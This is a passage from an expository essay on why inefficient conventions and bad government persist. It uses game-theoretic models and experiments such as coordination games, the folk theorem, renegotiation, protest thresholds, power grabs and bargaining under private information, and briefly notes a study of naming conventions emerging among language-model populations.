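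Belloc and Bowles (2013), in *The Persistence of Inferior Cultural-Institutional Conventions*, model how culture and institutions support each other. In a culture of subordination and reciprocity, accepting the role of serf or lord was a best response, and for people in those roles, keeping that culture was also a best response. Free cities and feudal manors could therefore exist side by side in the same part of medieval Germany. Belloc and Bowles conclude that an inferior convention persists longer the more inferior it is and the more rational and individualistic the population. The effect of rational individualism is easy to accept, because people who always do what is best for them, given what others do, will never start a change. But the claim that worse conventions last longer conflicts with the idea that dissatisfied people are more likely to deviate. If deviations rise steeply enough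 with dissatisfaction, the worst conventions should be the easiest to leave. I don't think theory alone can settle this, since the two conclusions depend on different assumptions about why people deviate.

### Conventions in the laboratory

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had students in seven groups of 14 to 16 choose a number from 1 to 7 in each of ten rounds. Each student's payment rose with the lowest number chosen in the group and fell with the student's own number. Each student earned $1.30 for the round if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. In the first round about 31% chose 7. Within a few rounds the lowest number was 1 in every group, and in the last round 72% of the students chose 1.

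The number of errors needed to move a group explains much of this. In a group of 15, one cautious person is enough to make everyone else want to go down, but 14 have to go up together before the fifteenth wants to follow. In a group of two, one person can lead in either direction, and most of the pairs that stayed together in the same study reached 7. The students had no conflict of interest and could all read the payoff table, so the groups stuck at 1 are a clear case of an entrenched equilibrium.

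A small group that refuses to give up can overturn a convention when scattered errors can't. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker, Brackbill and colleagues (2018) formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. Members were paired with changing partners and earned money when both gave the same name to a pictured face. Each group soon agreed on one name. The experimenters then brought in confederates who always used the same alternative name. The confederates failed to change the convention when they made up less than about a quarter of the group, but converted most of the group when they made up a quarter or slightly more.

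Since both names paid the same, a simple best-reply model would put the threshold at one half. Commitment probably explains much of the gap between that and the experiment's threshold, because committed dissenters stay while ordinary errors disappear after a period. If 20 of the hundred traders always used the new court, only nine errors among the other 80 would be needed to reach 29. That has a 1.8% chance of happening each period, and the average wait falls from 1.4 × 10¹⁴ periods to 54. Unlike the confederates, real dissenters usually bear the losses from persisting themselves, and no one in the experiment had a stake in the old name.

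In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) had subjects choose between two options and penalized them when they failed to match others. The subjects' preferences shifted gradually from the established option to the alternative. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the established option once it had become harmful. Groups that could set the penalty themselves often set it too high and so kept the harmful option. Most groups did abandon it when the experimenters helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change. That is encouraging, though a laboratory group is much easier to inform than a country.

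Conventions also form among AI systems. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game with populations of language models. Pairs of models chose names from a common list and remembered their recent encounters. Shared names emerged without central direction, and the populations favoured some names over others even when individual models had shown no such preference at the start. The committed group needed to overturn a convention ranged from about 2% to about two thirds of the population, depending on the model and the convention. These models were released in 2023 and 2024, and choosing a name is very different from governing, but such a wide range gives no reason to expect the human figure of a quarter to apply to AI systems.

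### Changing the game

Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues compare four ways to get a population out of a bad convention. A reformer can change the payoffs through taxes or subsidies, add an option, delete one, or replace one with another. They assume that the population stays at the old equilibrium if it is still an equilibrium after the reform, which they call *status-quo inertia*. In the example of the two courts, a subsidy s for using the new court raises the lone adopter's payoff from 1 to 1 + s. Any subsidy below 2 leaves the old court an equilibrium, so it fails. Adding a third, even better court also fails if a lone user would still lose by switching to it. Closing the old court succeeds because it leaves only the new one.

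These results follow almost directly from the assumption, and the model of errors gives a different verdict on subsidies.

| Subsidy for the new court | Share needed to tip | Errors needed among 100 people | Average wait at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/7 | 29 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ periods |
| 1 | 1/7 | 15 | 7,400 periods |
| 1.5 | 1/14 | 8 | 8 periods |

All three rows count as failures under status-quo inertia. Yet a subsidy of 1.5 would almost certainly work within a few dozen periods, and the government could stop paying it once everyone had moved. If people erred only 0.1% of the time, the same subsidy would have about a 2 in 10¹³ chance of working each period, and inertia would be an excellent approximation. So whether a half-measure can work depends on how often people already stray from the convention.

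Adding an option may also help people leave a bad convention. Weidenholzer reports a result by Kim and Wong that even an option so bad that no one should ever choose it can decide which convention lasts. In his example, the old convention gives a payoff of 3 and the better one gives 4. The added option does great harm to anyone who meets a person using it, and twice as much to followers of the old convention. If the harm is large enough, a single person who picks the added option by mistake makes everyone else want to switch to the better convention. In a population of 101, the harm would have to be about a hundred times the ordinary payoffs, so the added option is more like a disaster that the old convention handles badly than a reform anyone would propose.

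Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues prove that deletion and replacement work when the remaining game has a single, efficient equilibrium. They favour replacement because it points everyone to the same alternative, whereas people may not know which equilibrium to move to if several remain. They describe their historical cases, from the Six-Day War to the iPhone, as illustrations rather than tests. One of these cases shows deletion working in the wrong direction. According to the European Commission, Intel's arrangements required HP to buy at least 95% of its processors for business desktops from Intel, which largely removed the option of buying from its rival AMD.

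A regulator who can close the old court could also close the new one. Error, dissent or subsidy could then no longer move traders to the new court, and the old convention would last as long as the ban.

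## Threats that hold an arrangement in place

A trader who relied on the old court was doing what suited him best, given what the others did. But many bad arrangements require people to do things that hurt them even when everyone else goes along, such as informing on neighbours or paying for ceremonies that nobody enjoys. People comply because they expect others to punish them if they don't. Those others would often rather not punish anyone, so they must also expect to be punished if they don't do it.

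### A festival that nobody wants

Suppose that ten villagers trade with one another in every period. Each trade is worth 1/3 to each side, so a villager who trades with all nine neighbours gets 3. By custom, every villager also spends 1 per period on a festival that none of them values. Two rules support the custom:

- If a villager doesn't pay for the festival, the others refuse to trade with him in the next period.
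- If a villager trades with someone he should be refusing, the others refuse to trade with *him* in the next period.

If several villagers break the rules at once, the others do not punish them. With a discount factor of 0.9, a villager who skips the payment saves 1 now and loses 3 next period, which is worth 2.7 today. If he trades with an outcast, he gains 1/3 and loses the same 2.7. Doing both at once would gain him only 4/3, for the same loss. So everyone pays, and everyone would shun an offender. Each villager gets 2 per period, although they could all have 3 without the festival. The festival could cost each villager as much as 2.3, over three quarters of what the trade is worth, and still no one would gain by breaking the rules.

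Since no one breaks the rules, no one ever carries out the threat. A visitor would see a well-attended festival and no sign of coercion.

The villagers' strategies depend on what each of them did last period, even though a missed payment changes nobody's options or payoffs. Markov strategies, which ignore that kind of history, couldn't support the festival, because under them skipping the payment would save a villager 1 and have no other effect.

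### What the folk theorem permits

The *folk theorem* is the result that repeating a game can support a huge range of behaviour. It got its name because game theorists knew it informally before anyone published a proof. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved it for players who discount the future and make only threats they would be willing to carry out.

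The theorem uses each player's *reservation value*, the lowest payoff the others can hold him to when he does his best against them. A villager's reservation value is 0, because his neighbours can refuse to trade with him but can't make him pay for the festival. If the game can produce a set of average payoffs that gives every player more than his reservation value, some equilibrium yields those payoffs when the players are patient enough. In the village, this covers every payoff between 0 and 3 that is the same for all villagers.

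The hard part of the proof is getting players to punish, because punishing can hurt them more than it hurts the offender. In an older proof, for players who don't discount the future, anyone who fails to punish faces a longer punishment, anyone who fails to carry *that* out faces a longer one still, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this can break down once players discount, because distant periods add very little to a punishment's severity. In their example, the punisher loses 2 per period while the offender gets 0, and each further level of threats requires more patience than the one before.

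Rewards can make players willing to punish even when punishing hurts them. If a player departs from the plan, the others hold him to his reservation value long enough to wipe out his gain. Each punisher then receives a small permanent bonus. A player who refuses to punish loses his bonus and is punished next. If players are sufficiently patient, even a tiny permanent bonus outweighs the temporary loss from punishing.

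This works only if the group can reward the punishers without giving the offender the same reward. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin therefore assume *full dimensionality*, which means that each player's payoff can rise or fall separately from the others'. Two players don't need this assumption, because they can hold down each other's payoffs at the same time.

Threats can't push people who share every gain and loss all the way down to their reservation values, as an example with three players shows. Each player chooses one of two options, and all three get 1 if they choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, yet no equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4. Whatever the three plan to do, at least one can immediately secure an expected payoff of 1/4 by changing his choice. The others can't deter him,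 because the worst they can threaten is the worst equilibrium, which would hurt them as much as him. Such players may still end up with a quarter of what they could have had.

The theorem also assumes that players see what the others have done. If the villagers saw only the size of the festival bonfire, they might know that someone hadn't paid but not whom to shun. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) extends the result to players who see only noisy public outcomes. Its main condition is, roughly, that one player's departure must change the probabilities of those outcomes differently from another's. Threats can therefore hold a bad arrangement in place without complete surveillance if the evidence usually points to the right person.

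A known end date can make these threats ineffective. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, players who know which round is last will cheat in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they cheat there too, and so on back to the first round. But if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an unusual type who punishes cheating even against their own interest, cooperation can last for most of a long game. Fudenberg and Maskin show that different assumptions about the unusual type can support, at least approximately, every outcome that two players could sustain if the game never ended.

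The folk theorem is therefore a weak explanation of any particular arrangement. It permits the wasteful festival, but it also permits free trade without a festival, a festival that feeds the poor, and a festival in alternate years. The threats explain why no villager abandons the custom on their own, but not why the village has this custom rather than a better one. The theorem also gives no exit rate. An arrangement that depends on beliefs about who will punish whom could last for centuries, or end within a week if those beliefs changed, even if everyone's payoffs stayed the same.

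### When everyone would rather forgive

Fudenberg and Maskin require only that no player gains by being the only one to back out of a punishment. Players who can talk might all agree to drop the punishment. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989), two players can renegotiate after every round.

Two neighbours play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gets 3 and the other gets −1. A threat to cheat for ever after any breach can sustain cooperation if their discount factors are at least 1/3. But after a breach, both would do better to go back to cooperating than to carry out the threat, and if they expect to do that, the threat won't deter cheating.

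Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another. Punishing a breach with endless mutual cheating fails this test, but a different punishment passes. The offender cooperates for one period while the victim cheats, and then both cooperate again. The victim gets 3 during the punishment, so he has no reason to waive it. This punishment also works at any discount factor of at least 1/3. Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) with showing that renegotiation-proof cooperation in this game needs no extra patience, which they note is unusual.

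In the village, each neighbour who shuns an offender loses a trade, so everyone, including the offender, would gain by carrying on as if nothing had happened. The original rules therefore fail the same test. Now suppose that an outcast must also pay 0.4 to each neighbour, and faces the same penalty again if he refuses. Each neighbour loses 1/3 from shunning him but gains 0.4, so the neighbours no longer want to forgive him. The offender prefers to pay, because paying and returning to normal is worth 13.4 to him in total, while delaying by one period is worth about 12.1. The wasteful festival now passes the test. In general, a bad arrangement is much harder to end by agreement if punishers profit from punishing, as informers do when they receive a share of the property that the state confiscates.

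For two patient players, Farrell and Maskin show that an outcome can be renegotiation-proof if each player faces a punishment that leaves him worse off than normal, even when he responds as well as he can, and gives the other player at least the normal payoff. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, show that almost every two-player game has an efficient renegotiation-proof equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

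The weak test compares an equilibrium's continuations only with one another. Two traders who always use the old court, whatever has happened, pass automatically because their plan has only one continuation. A *strongly* renegotiation-proof equilibrium must also have no continuation that is worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. This rules out the old court, since both traders would get 5 at the new one. Some games have no equilibrium that meets the strong condition, such as Farrell and Maskin's example of a market where two patient firms compete on price. Bernheim and Ray, who independently arrived at the weak condition in the same year, proposed an intermediate standard that some equilibrium always meets. Under their standard, players can reject a tempting alternative if it is itself open to a similar objection.

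These results offer only limited reassurance about bad government because they assume that the players can meet, agree and change course together. If the elite and citizens in the autocracy could do that, they would already be free. Farrell and Maskin also doubt that their concepts suit games with more than two players, since smaller groups could make separate deals.

Proposing or agreeing to a change can also be dangerous. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by Asheim in which a player can agree to drop a punishment, cheat, and then insist on returning to the old norm, so others are wary of agreeing. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* treats proposals as moves in the game, so players can respond by harming whoever made a proposal and rewarding whoever refused it. A regime that jails people for suggesting reform and promotes those who report them works in much the same way, even though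 everyone might accept the reform if someone else proposed it.

### When people move in turn

Assuming that players move simultaneously also favours bad equilibria. Suppose two officials each choose between an old procedure and a new one. Each gets 3 if both use the old procedure, 5 if both use the new one, and 0 if they differ. If they choose at the same time in every period, they can stay with the old procedure for ever, however patient they are.

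If the two officials instead take turns, each choice stays in force while the other official decides. The first to switch gets 0 for one period. The second then gains by following, and both get 5 from then on. Switching first is worth more than staying at 3 if the discount factor is above 0.6. Lagunoff and Matsui (1996) show in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* that sufficiently patient players in such games always reach the best outcome. This holds for any finite number of players, as long as no two ever move at once.

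Once both officials use the new procedure, the threat of retaliation can't make either of them go back to the old one. An official would go back only to avoid a punishment for staying. That punishment would hurt the punisher just as much, so he would carry it out only to avoid a still worse one, and so on. Payoffs can't fall without limit, so the chain of threats has to stop, and then neither official has a reason to go back.

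Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2013) reach a similar conclusion for two players who can revise their plans at separate random moments before a deadline. If one outcome is best for both, it is the only equilibrium outcome. If the players prefer different equilibria, one equilibrium still prevails, and which one depends partly on how often each player can revise.

The argument depends heavily on the players having identical interests. Lagunoff and Matsui point out that once payoffs vary independently, the folk theorem applies again to very patient players, even if they move in turn, because one player can then inflict a loss on another without suffering an equal one. Suppose instead that the players agree on the best outcome but rank the others differently. If they are moderately patient and every other outcome is much worse than the best, the best can again be the only equilibrium outcome,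 but more patience can bring bad equilibria back.

Taking turns could help colleagues stuck with a bad procedure, or perhaps allies with a common enemy. It is much less likely to help citizens against a ruler, because the ruler usually has something to lose from the change.

### Citizens who must restrain a ruler together

The threats that protect good government also need coordination. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose interests differ. A ruler respects limits on his power only if enough citizens would act together against a breach, because otherwise respecting them is not in his interest.

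A version with two groups of citizens shows the difficulty. The ruler can take 3 per period from either group or from both. If both groups resist, he gets nothing and loses office. A group loses 1 by resisting, and achieves nothing if it resists alone. When the ruler takes from only one group, the other gains nothing in that period by helping it resist.

The untouched group may still help, to protect itself later. Suppose both groups expect all resistance to end if either fails to help the other, after which every ruler takes 3 from each group in every period. The untouched group loses 1 now if it helps, and 3 in every later period if it refuses. It will therefore help if its discount factor is at least 1/4. If the ruler offers the untouched group 1 of the 3 he takes, the required discount factor rises to 2/5.

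The ruler could instead exploit the same group for ever and keep paying the other. The exploited group can't stop him on its own, and the favoured group has no reason to help. This is an equilibrium however patient the players are, and limited government doesn't Pareto-dominate it, since the ruler and the favoured group both prefer the exploitation. Weingast concludes that citizens acting separately have trouble overcoming such asymmetries.

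A clear public rule can help each group predict what the other will do. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* summarises the economic work on self-enforcing constitutions, and the first condition it lists is that the constitution publicly sets sufficiently clear limits on the ruler. Dragu and Polborn (2013) point out in *The Administrative Foundations of the Rule of Law* that officials who receive illegal orders face a similar coordination problem among themselves. Forgiveness weakens this protection, as it weakens any other threat. Once a ruler has broken a limit, both groups may prefer a settlement to a costly uprising, and a ruler who expects this has less reason to respect the limit.

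### What private information adds

Resistance and submission can both be equilibria in Weingast's setting, as in the autocracy. Giving each person slightly different information, as in a type of model called a *global game*, can leave only one equilibrium.

Suppose a regime falls if the share of citizens who protest is at least equal to the regime's strength, a number usually between 0 and 1. Protesting lowers a citizen's payoff by 0.7, and a protester gains 1 if the regime falls. If everyone knows the strength is 0.5, everyone protesting and no one protesting are both equilibria.

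If each citizen sees the regime's strength with a small private error, and has no other information that favours one value over another, there is only one equilibrium, in which citizens protest if the regime looks weaker than some cut-off. A citizen who sees exactly the cut-off can't tell whether most others saw a weaker or a stronger regime, and every turnout from 0 to 100% seems equally likely to him. If the cut-off is 0.3, he gives the regime a 70% chance of falling, which leaves him indifferent between protesting and staying at home. If the cut-off were higher, a citizen who saw exactly that value would stay at home, and if it were lower, he would gain by also protesting when the regime looked slightly stronger.

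Regimes with strengths between 0.3 and 1 therefore survive, even though a protest by everyone would end them and every citizen knows the strength almost exactly. Citizens lack shared certainty about what the others will do. If the ruler raises the cost of protesting from 0.7 to 0.8, the cut-off falls to 0.2. So the theory predicts that repression works partly by making each citizen more doubtful that others will turn out. (The argument also requires some chance, however small, that the regime is so weak that protesting pays regardless of the others, or so strong that it never does.)

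By this reasoning, the autocracy in the first section would be fragile. If the elite defy the ruler alone, they lose 1, while a successful joint revolt gains them 17. They would join if they saw even a 1 in 18 chance that the citizens would revolt, and the citizens need only a 1 in 27 chance that the elite will. A ruler who understood this would punish a failed revolt much more harshly. If the elite stood to lose more than 17, they would want better than even odds that the citizens would revolt before joining.

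Public information can bring both equilibria back. If a public signal is precise enough compared with what people see privately, everyone can rely on it and expect others to do the same. Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argues that an election calendar can serve as such a signal. Citizens may disagree about how well the ruler has governed, but they can all see that he has cancelled an election. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, treat the election result itself as a public signal of the ruler's popularity. In their model, losers may step down because citizens know enough about each other's preferences to coordinate a massive protest. A ruler might therefore prefer controlling the news to persuading anyone, since people who can't tell what others know find it hard to act together even if they all want the same thing.

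### Power grabs that no one can punish

Every threat so far works only if someone can carry it out after the offence. Suppose two partners share power and each gets a share *s* of a total of 1 per period. Either can try to seize everything. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails, the partner who made it gets 0 for ever.

First, suppose that a successful grab lasts one period, after which the others remove the usurper and exclude him forever. Sharing power is worth s + sδ + sδ² + ... = s/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. The grab yields 1 once, with probability *p*, so it is worth *p*. Sharing is therefore at least as good if s/(1 − δ) ≥ *p*, which means δ ≥ 1 − s/*p*. With an equal share and a 60% chance of success, the threshold is 1 − 0.5/0.6, or 1/6, and almost anyone would be patient enough to meet it.

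If success is permanent, the grab is worth p/(1 − δ) instead. Patience multiplies the value of the grab and the value of sharing by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the partner's choice. He holds back only if *s* is at least *p*. With a share of 0.5 and a 60% chance of success, he makes the attempt however patient he is.

| How long a successful grab lasts | Discount factor needed to deter it (s = 0.5, p = 0.6) |
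|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.17 |
| 10 periods | 0.84 |
| 100 periods | 0.982 |
| 1,000 periods | 0.998 |
| For ever | None is high enough |

The same calculation works if the usurper's rule has a constant chance of ending after each period (the exit rate) and he gets 0 forever once it ends. At a discount factor of 0.9, an exit rate of 2.2% is enough to deter the attempt, and at 0.99, 0.2% is enough. A small chance of losing power each period can deter someone who cares about the distant future, because he expects to face it many times. If the chance is zero, his patience makes no difference. A nearly absorbing state can therefore deter a patient partner where an absorbing one can't, even though an outsider might not be able to tell them apart for centuries.

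Dividing power differently may not stop partners from trying to seize it. If only one partner could succeed, a larger share might satisfy him. But if each has a 60% chance of taking power permanently by moving first, each needs a share of at least 0.6, and the shares can't add up to more than 1. When the others can undo a grab after one period, each needs only 0.06 at a discount factor of 0.9. A permanent prize also gives each partner a reason to fear the other, since someone who expects his partner to strike next period has little to lose by striking now. With more partners, a smaller chance of success is enough to make a grab worthwhile. Ten partners with equal shares each have reason to try once their chance of permanent success is above 10%, although ten partners may also be better at stopping one another.

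These results assume that holding all the power is worth twice as much as holding half. If half is worth 70% as much to a partner as the whole, a 60% chance of seizing the whole doesn't tempt him. This probably describes many comfortable officials, though not the people most likely to plan a coup. A harsher penalty for failure also helps deter a power grab, because the others can still impose it after the grab fails.

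A challenger's chance of success also depends on other people's help. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that an established ruler is tempted to neglect the supporters who brought him to power, unless they can judge him collectively. People who foresee this may refuse to help a challenger they could never remove.

### Why the folk theorem stops at an absorbing state

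Governance games are a type of *stochastic game*, in which the players' actions affect which game they face next. The folk theorem extends to many of these games. Dutta's 1995 result, as set out by Lagunoff and Matsui, requires full dimensionality. The long-run average payoffs that the players can reach must also be the same in every state, and so must the lowest long-run payoff to which the others can hold each player. Under these conditions, sufficiently patient players can sustain approximately any feasible payoffs above those minimums. In 2011, Hörner, Sugaya, Takahashi and Vieille extended the approach to players who see only noisy public signals of what others have done. Their result also requires that the long-run possibilities don't depend on where the game starts.

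This assumption is reasonable if every state is temporary. Suppose a usurper's rule always ends eventually and the partners can then share power again. Very patient players care little about how long the interruption lasts, so their long-run possibilities are nearly the same during it as before. The threat of exclusion also remains available.

A permanent grab violates the assumption. The partners can reach an equal split or any other division of power before it, but from then on the usurper always gets 1 and the other partner gets 0. The other partner can no longer do anything that affects the usurper, even if he remembers the betrayal and would punish it however much it hurt him. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees good equilibria for patient players, although some games with absorbing states still have them, as this one does when *s* is at least *p*. The partners can deter a grab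 only before it succeeds, by reducing its chance of success, raising the penalty for failure, or making it worthwhile to keep sharing power.

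## Reforms blocked by vetoes and private information

A republic that yielded 15 in total could buy out the landowners' council from the first section. Rodrik (1996), in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, points out that models of delayed reform don't explain why, if a reform creates a surplus and the quarrel is over who gets it, no one pays the losers to accept it.

If everyone knows what everyone else would gain or lose, and bargaining costs nothing, a group will make every change that raises its total welfare and use payments to leave all its members better off. This idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, and Lehrer and Neeman (2000) take it as their benchmark in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*. The payments also have to be enforceable, and the next section covers cases where they aren't. But even if every promise is binding, the citizens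 need to know how much to offer. The elite get 11 under the council and would accept anything above that, so they have reason to claim that they need 13.

### Buying out an office-holder

Suppose a reform requires one man to give up his office. Keeping it is worth *s* to him, and his departure is worth *b* to the reformers. The two values are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each side knows only its own value. A deal is worthwhile whenever *b* is larger than *s*, which happens half the time. The average gain in those cases is 1/3, so the average over all cases is 1/6, counting cases without a worthwhile deal as zero.

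*Mechanism design* studies what any procedure for reaching such a decision could achieve. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns what people report or do into a collective decision and payments. Ideally, it would produce a deal whenever one is worthwhile and also meet three conditions:

- **Incentive compatibility:** each side does best by reporting its valuation honestly if the other does.
- **Voluntary participation:** neither side, knowing its own valuation, expects to lose by taking part. In effect, each has a veto.
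- **Budget balance:** the payments come from the two sides themselves.

Economists use the *revelation principle* to limit their analysis to mechanisms in which each side reports its valuation honestly. These mechanisms can reproduce the outcome of any bargaining game in which each side makes its best moves. A mediator could ask each side for its true valuation and then make the moves that side would have made. If a side could gain by lying to the mediator, its original moves would not have been its best ones.

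Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mechanism can do all of this if the two ranges of possible valuations overlap and every part of both ranges has positive probability. For example, in a scheme where the reformers pay *s* and the office-holder receives *b*, neither side's report affects its own price, so lying can only lose it a good deal or commit it to a bad one. But the office-holder receives more than the reformers pay, and the average shortfall is 1/6, as large as the entire gain from making every worthwhile deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no scheme that meets the other conditions has a smaller shortfall.

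Without outside money, the best mechanism produces a deal only when *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4. The two sides can achieve this by naming prices at the same time and splitting the difference if the offer is at least as high as the demand. In equilibrium, the office-holder demands 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and the reformers offer 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If the office is worth 0.5 to him and his departure is worth 0.7 to them, he demands 0.58 and they offer 0.55, so he stays.

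| Arrangement | Chance of a deal | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both valuations known to everyone | 50% | 100% |
| Best mechanism with two vetoes | 9/32, or 28% | 27/32, or 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 25% | 75% |
| Broker who maximises his own profit | 12.5% | 50% |

The best mechanism misses nearly half of the worthwhile deals, but those are the deals that offer the smallest gains. Further rounds of haggling can waste time but can't improve on this result, because the theorem covers every bargaining game that either side may refuse to play. Rodrik describes a model by Alesina and Drazen in which two groups both suffer from high inflation, but the first to give in pays more of the taxes that end it. Neither knows how much the other is suffering, so both wait. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* finds that bargainers who lose a lot from delay are at a disadvantage, which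 favours a ruler who lives comfortably through a crisis.

The theorem has exceptions. If everyone knows that the reformers value the departure more than any office-holder could value the office, a fixed price between the two ranges always produces a deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another case, in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. They also assume that a unit of money is worth the same to people however much they have. Garratt and Pycia drop that assumption in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014), and conclude in a later version that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk or if changes in wealth affect their choices enough. Those conditions could well hold in the sale of a house, but it is less clear that they hold for a ruler who fears prison once he leaves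 office.

An outsider could remove the block by contributing 1/6 on average. But regular payments to departing rulers would make their offices more attractive to seize, and whoever paid would probably want some influence over the successor. A mediator with his own interests could make things worse. The profit-maximising broker in the table arranges a deal only when the gap is at least 1/2, and he keeps half of what the deal yields.

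Better information also helps, but its effects depend on who has it. If everyone knows *s*, a rule that sets the price at *s* produces every worthwhile deal. If the office-holder can name a final price instead, he asks for (1 + *s*)/2 and half of the worthwhile deals fail. If he also knows *b*, all of those deals go through, but he can demand nearly all of the gain. Similarly, a government that could measure exactly what reform was worth to its citizens could use that information to set the price it charges them.

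Compulsion can also restore efficiency. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with showing that honest reporting, a balanced budget and efficiency are compatible if people can't refuse to take part. In the example, a court could order the office-holder to leave whenever the reported *b* exceeds the reported *s*, and order the reformers to pay him 1/4 + (*b*² − *s*²)/2 whether he leaves or not. (If the figure is negative, he pays them.) Honest reporting is then best for both sides, and each gains 1/12 on average. But an office-holder who values the office at 1 never leaves and still expects to pay 1/12. Anyone who values it above about 0.59 expects to lose, so roughly 41% of office-holders would refuse if they could. A court powerful enough to impose this scheme on a ruler could also impose worse things on everyone else.

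### When everyone has a veto

Vetoes do much more damage in large groups. Suppose every member of an assembly can block a reform. Each member has a 50% chance of gaining 3 from it and a 50% chance of losing 1, and only that member knows which. The expected gain is 1 per member, so in an assembly of 100 the total gains will almost certainly exceed the total losses.

A loser will agree only if he receives at least 1. A member who gains could pretend to be a loser and end up with 3 + 1 = 4, so the mechanism must leave him at least as well off as pretending would. Each loser in a successful reform therefore costs the budget 5, of which 1 is his own compensation and 4 is needed to stop a gainer from posing as a loser. Each gainer brings in 3. The payments can balance only if, on average, gainers make up at least five eighths of the assembly when the reform passes. As the assembly grows, its share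 of gainers settles near one half, and a share as high as five eighths becomes very rare.

| Members | Chance that the reform is worthwhile | Highest possible chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 21% |
| 100 | Over 99.999% | 1.6% |

With 1,000 members, the chance of agreement is below one in a hundred trillion.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove that if everyone must agree and people's private valuations are independent, then under very mild conditions the chance of agreeing on a worthwhile change tends to zero as the group grows. They also give an example where this happens even though everyone knows the change is worthwhile.

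In a small group, a member who exaggerates his losses risks blocking a reform that he wants. This risk no longer deters him in a large group, where his report hardly affects the decision. Lehrer and Neeman extend the argument to people who know much about their neighbours' preferences but little about strangers'. They assume that the procedure is anonymous, meaning that it depends on how many people report each preference and not on who reports it. As the group grows, either the outcome approaches the status quo or the procedure harms some people against their will.

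They cite American oil fields as an example. Several owners often drill into the same field, and they would extract more oil if they ran it as one unit. Although this was generally agreed, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully under joint operation in 1975, more than a century after the first discovery of oil in the country. Oil companies had money, lawyers and enforceable contracts, which is more than most citizens have when they bargain over a constitution. However, the case doesn't separate the effect of private information from that of other obstacles to agreement.

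Replacing unanimity with simple majority rule would raise the assembly of 100's chance of passing the reform from 1.6% to about 46%. The assembly would still reject it more often than not, because all votes count equally even though the gainers gain three times as much as the losers lose. If the reform passed, the losers would get no compensation. Majority rule would also let 51 members pass a measure that gives them 1 each and costs the other 49 members 3 each. An outside donor could get the reform passed without removing the veto, but would have to pay every member 1, which adds up to as much as the whole reform is worth.

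Correlated information offers another way out. If members who gain from a reform tend to expect others to gain, the mechanism can attach a bet to each report that pays off only for someone with the matching beliefs. A gainer who poses as a loser then has to take a bet he expects to lose. Lehrer and Neeman describe results by Crémer, McLean and others in which even a slight correlation makes almost any decision rule possible. But the designer has to know exactly which beliefs go with which preferences. That knowledge would also make it easy for a state to find its opponents, though Lehrer and Neeman doubt that anyone could have it about named individuals in a large population.

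### Concentrated and divided control

Having many participants doesn't cause trouble when people can trade in pairs. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) cites a calculation that a market with six buyers and six sellers can achieve 99.31% of the possible gains if valuations are uniformly distributed, as in the office-holder example. No trade in that market needs the consent of all twelve people.

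Suppose two factions hold an office in alternate years, so each owns half of it. The office is worth between 0 and 1 to each faction, as before, and each knows only its own valuation. They agree to bid for permanent possession, and the higher bidder pays the other faction half of the winning bid. In equilibrium, each bids two thirds of its valuation. If the valuations are 0.6 and 0.3, the first faction bids 0.4 and pays the second 0.2. The first gains a half share it values at 0.3, and the second gives up a half share it values at 0.15. The office always goes to the faction that values it more, and each faction expects to gain from taking part, whatever its valuation.

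This works because neither faction knows whether it will buy or sell. A sole owner can only sell, so he always wants to exaggerate what his property is worth, but a half-owner who exaggerates may have to buy the other half at an inflated price. Cramton and colleagues prove that equal partners can always dissolve a partnership efficiently when their valuations are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that a sole owner can never be sure of an efficient sale.

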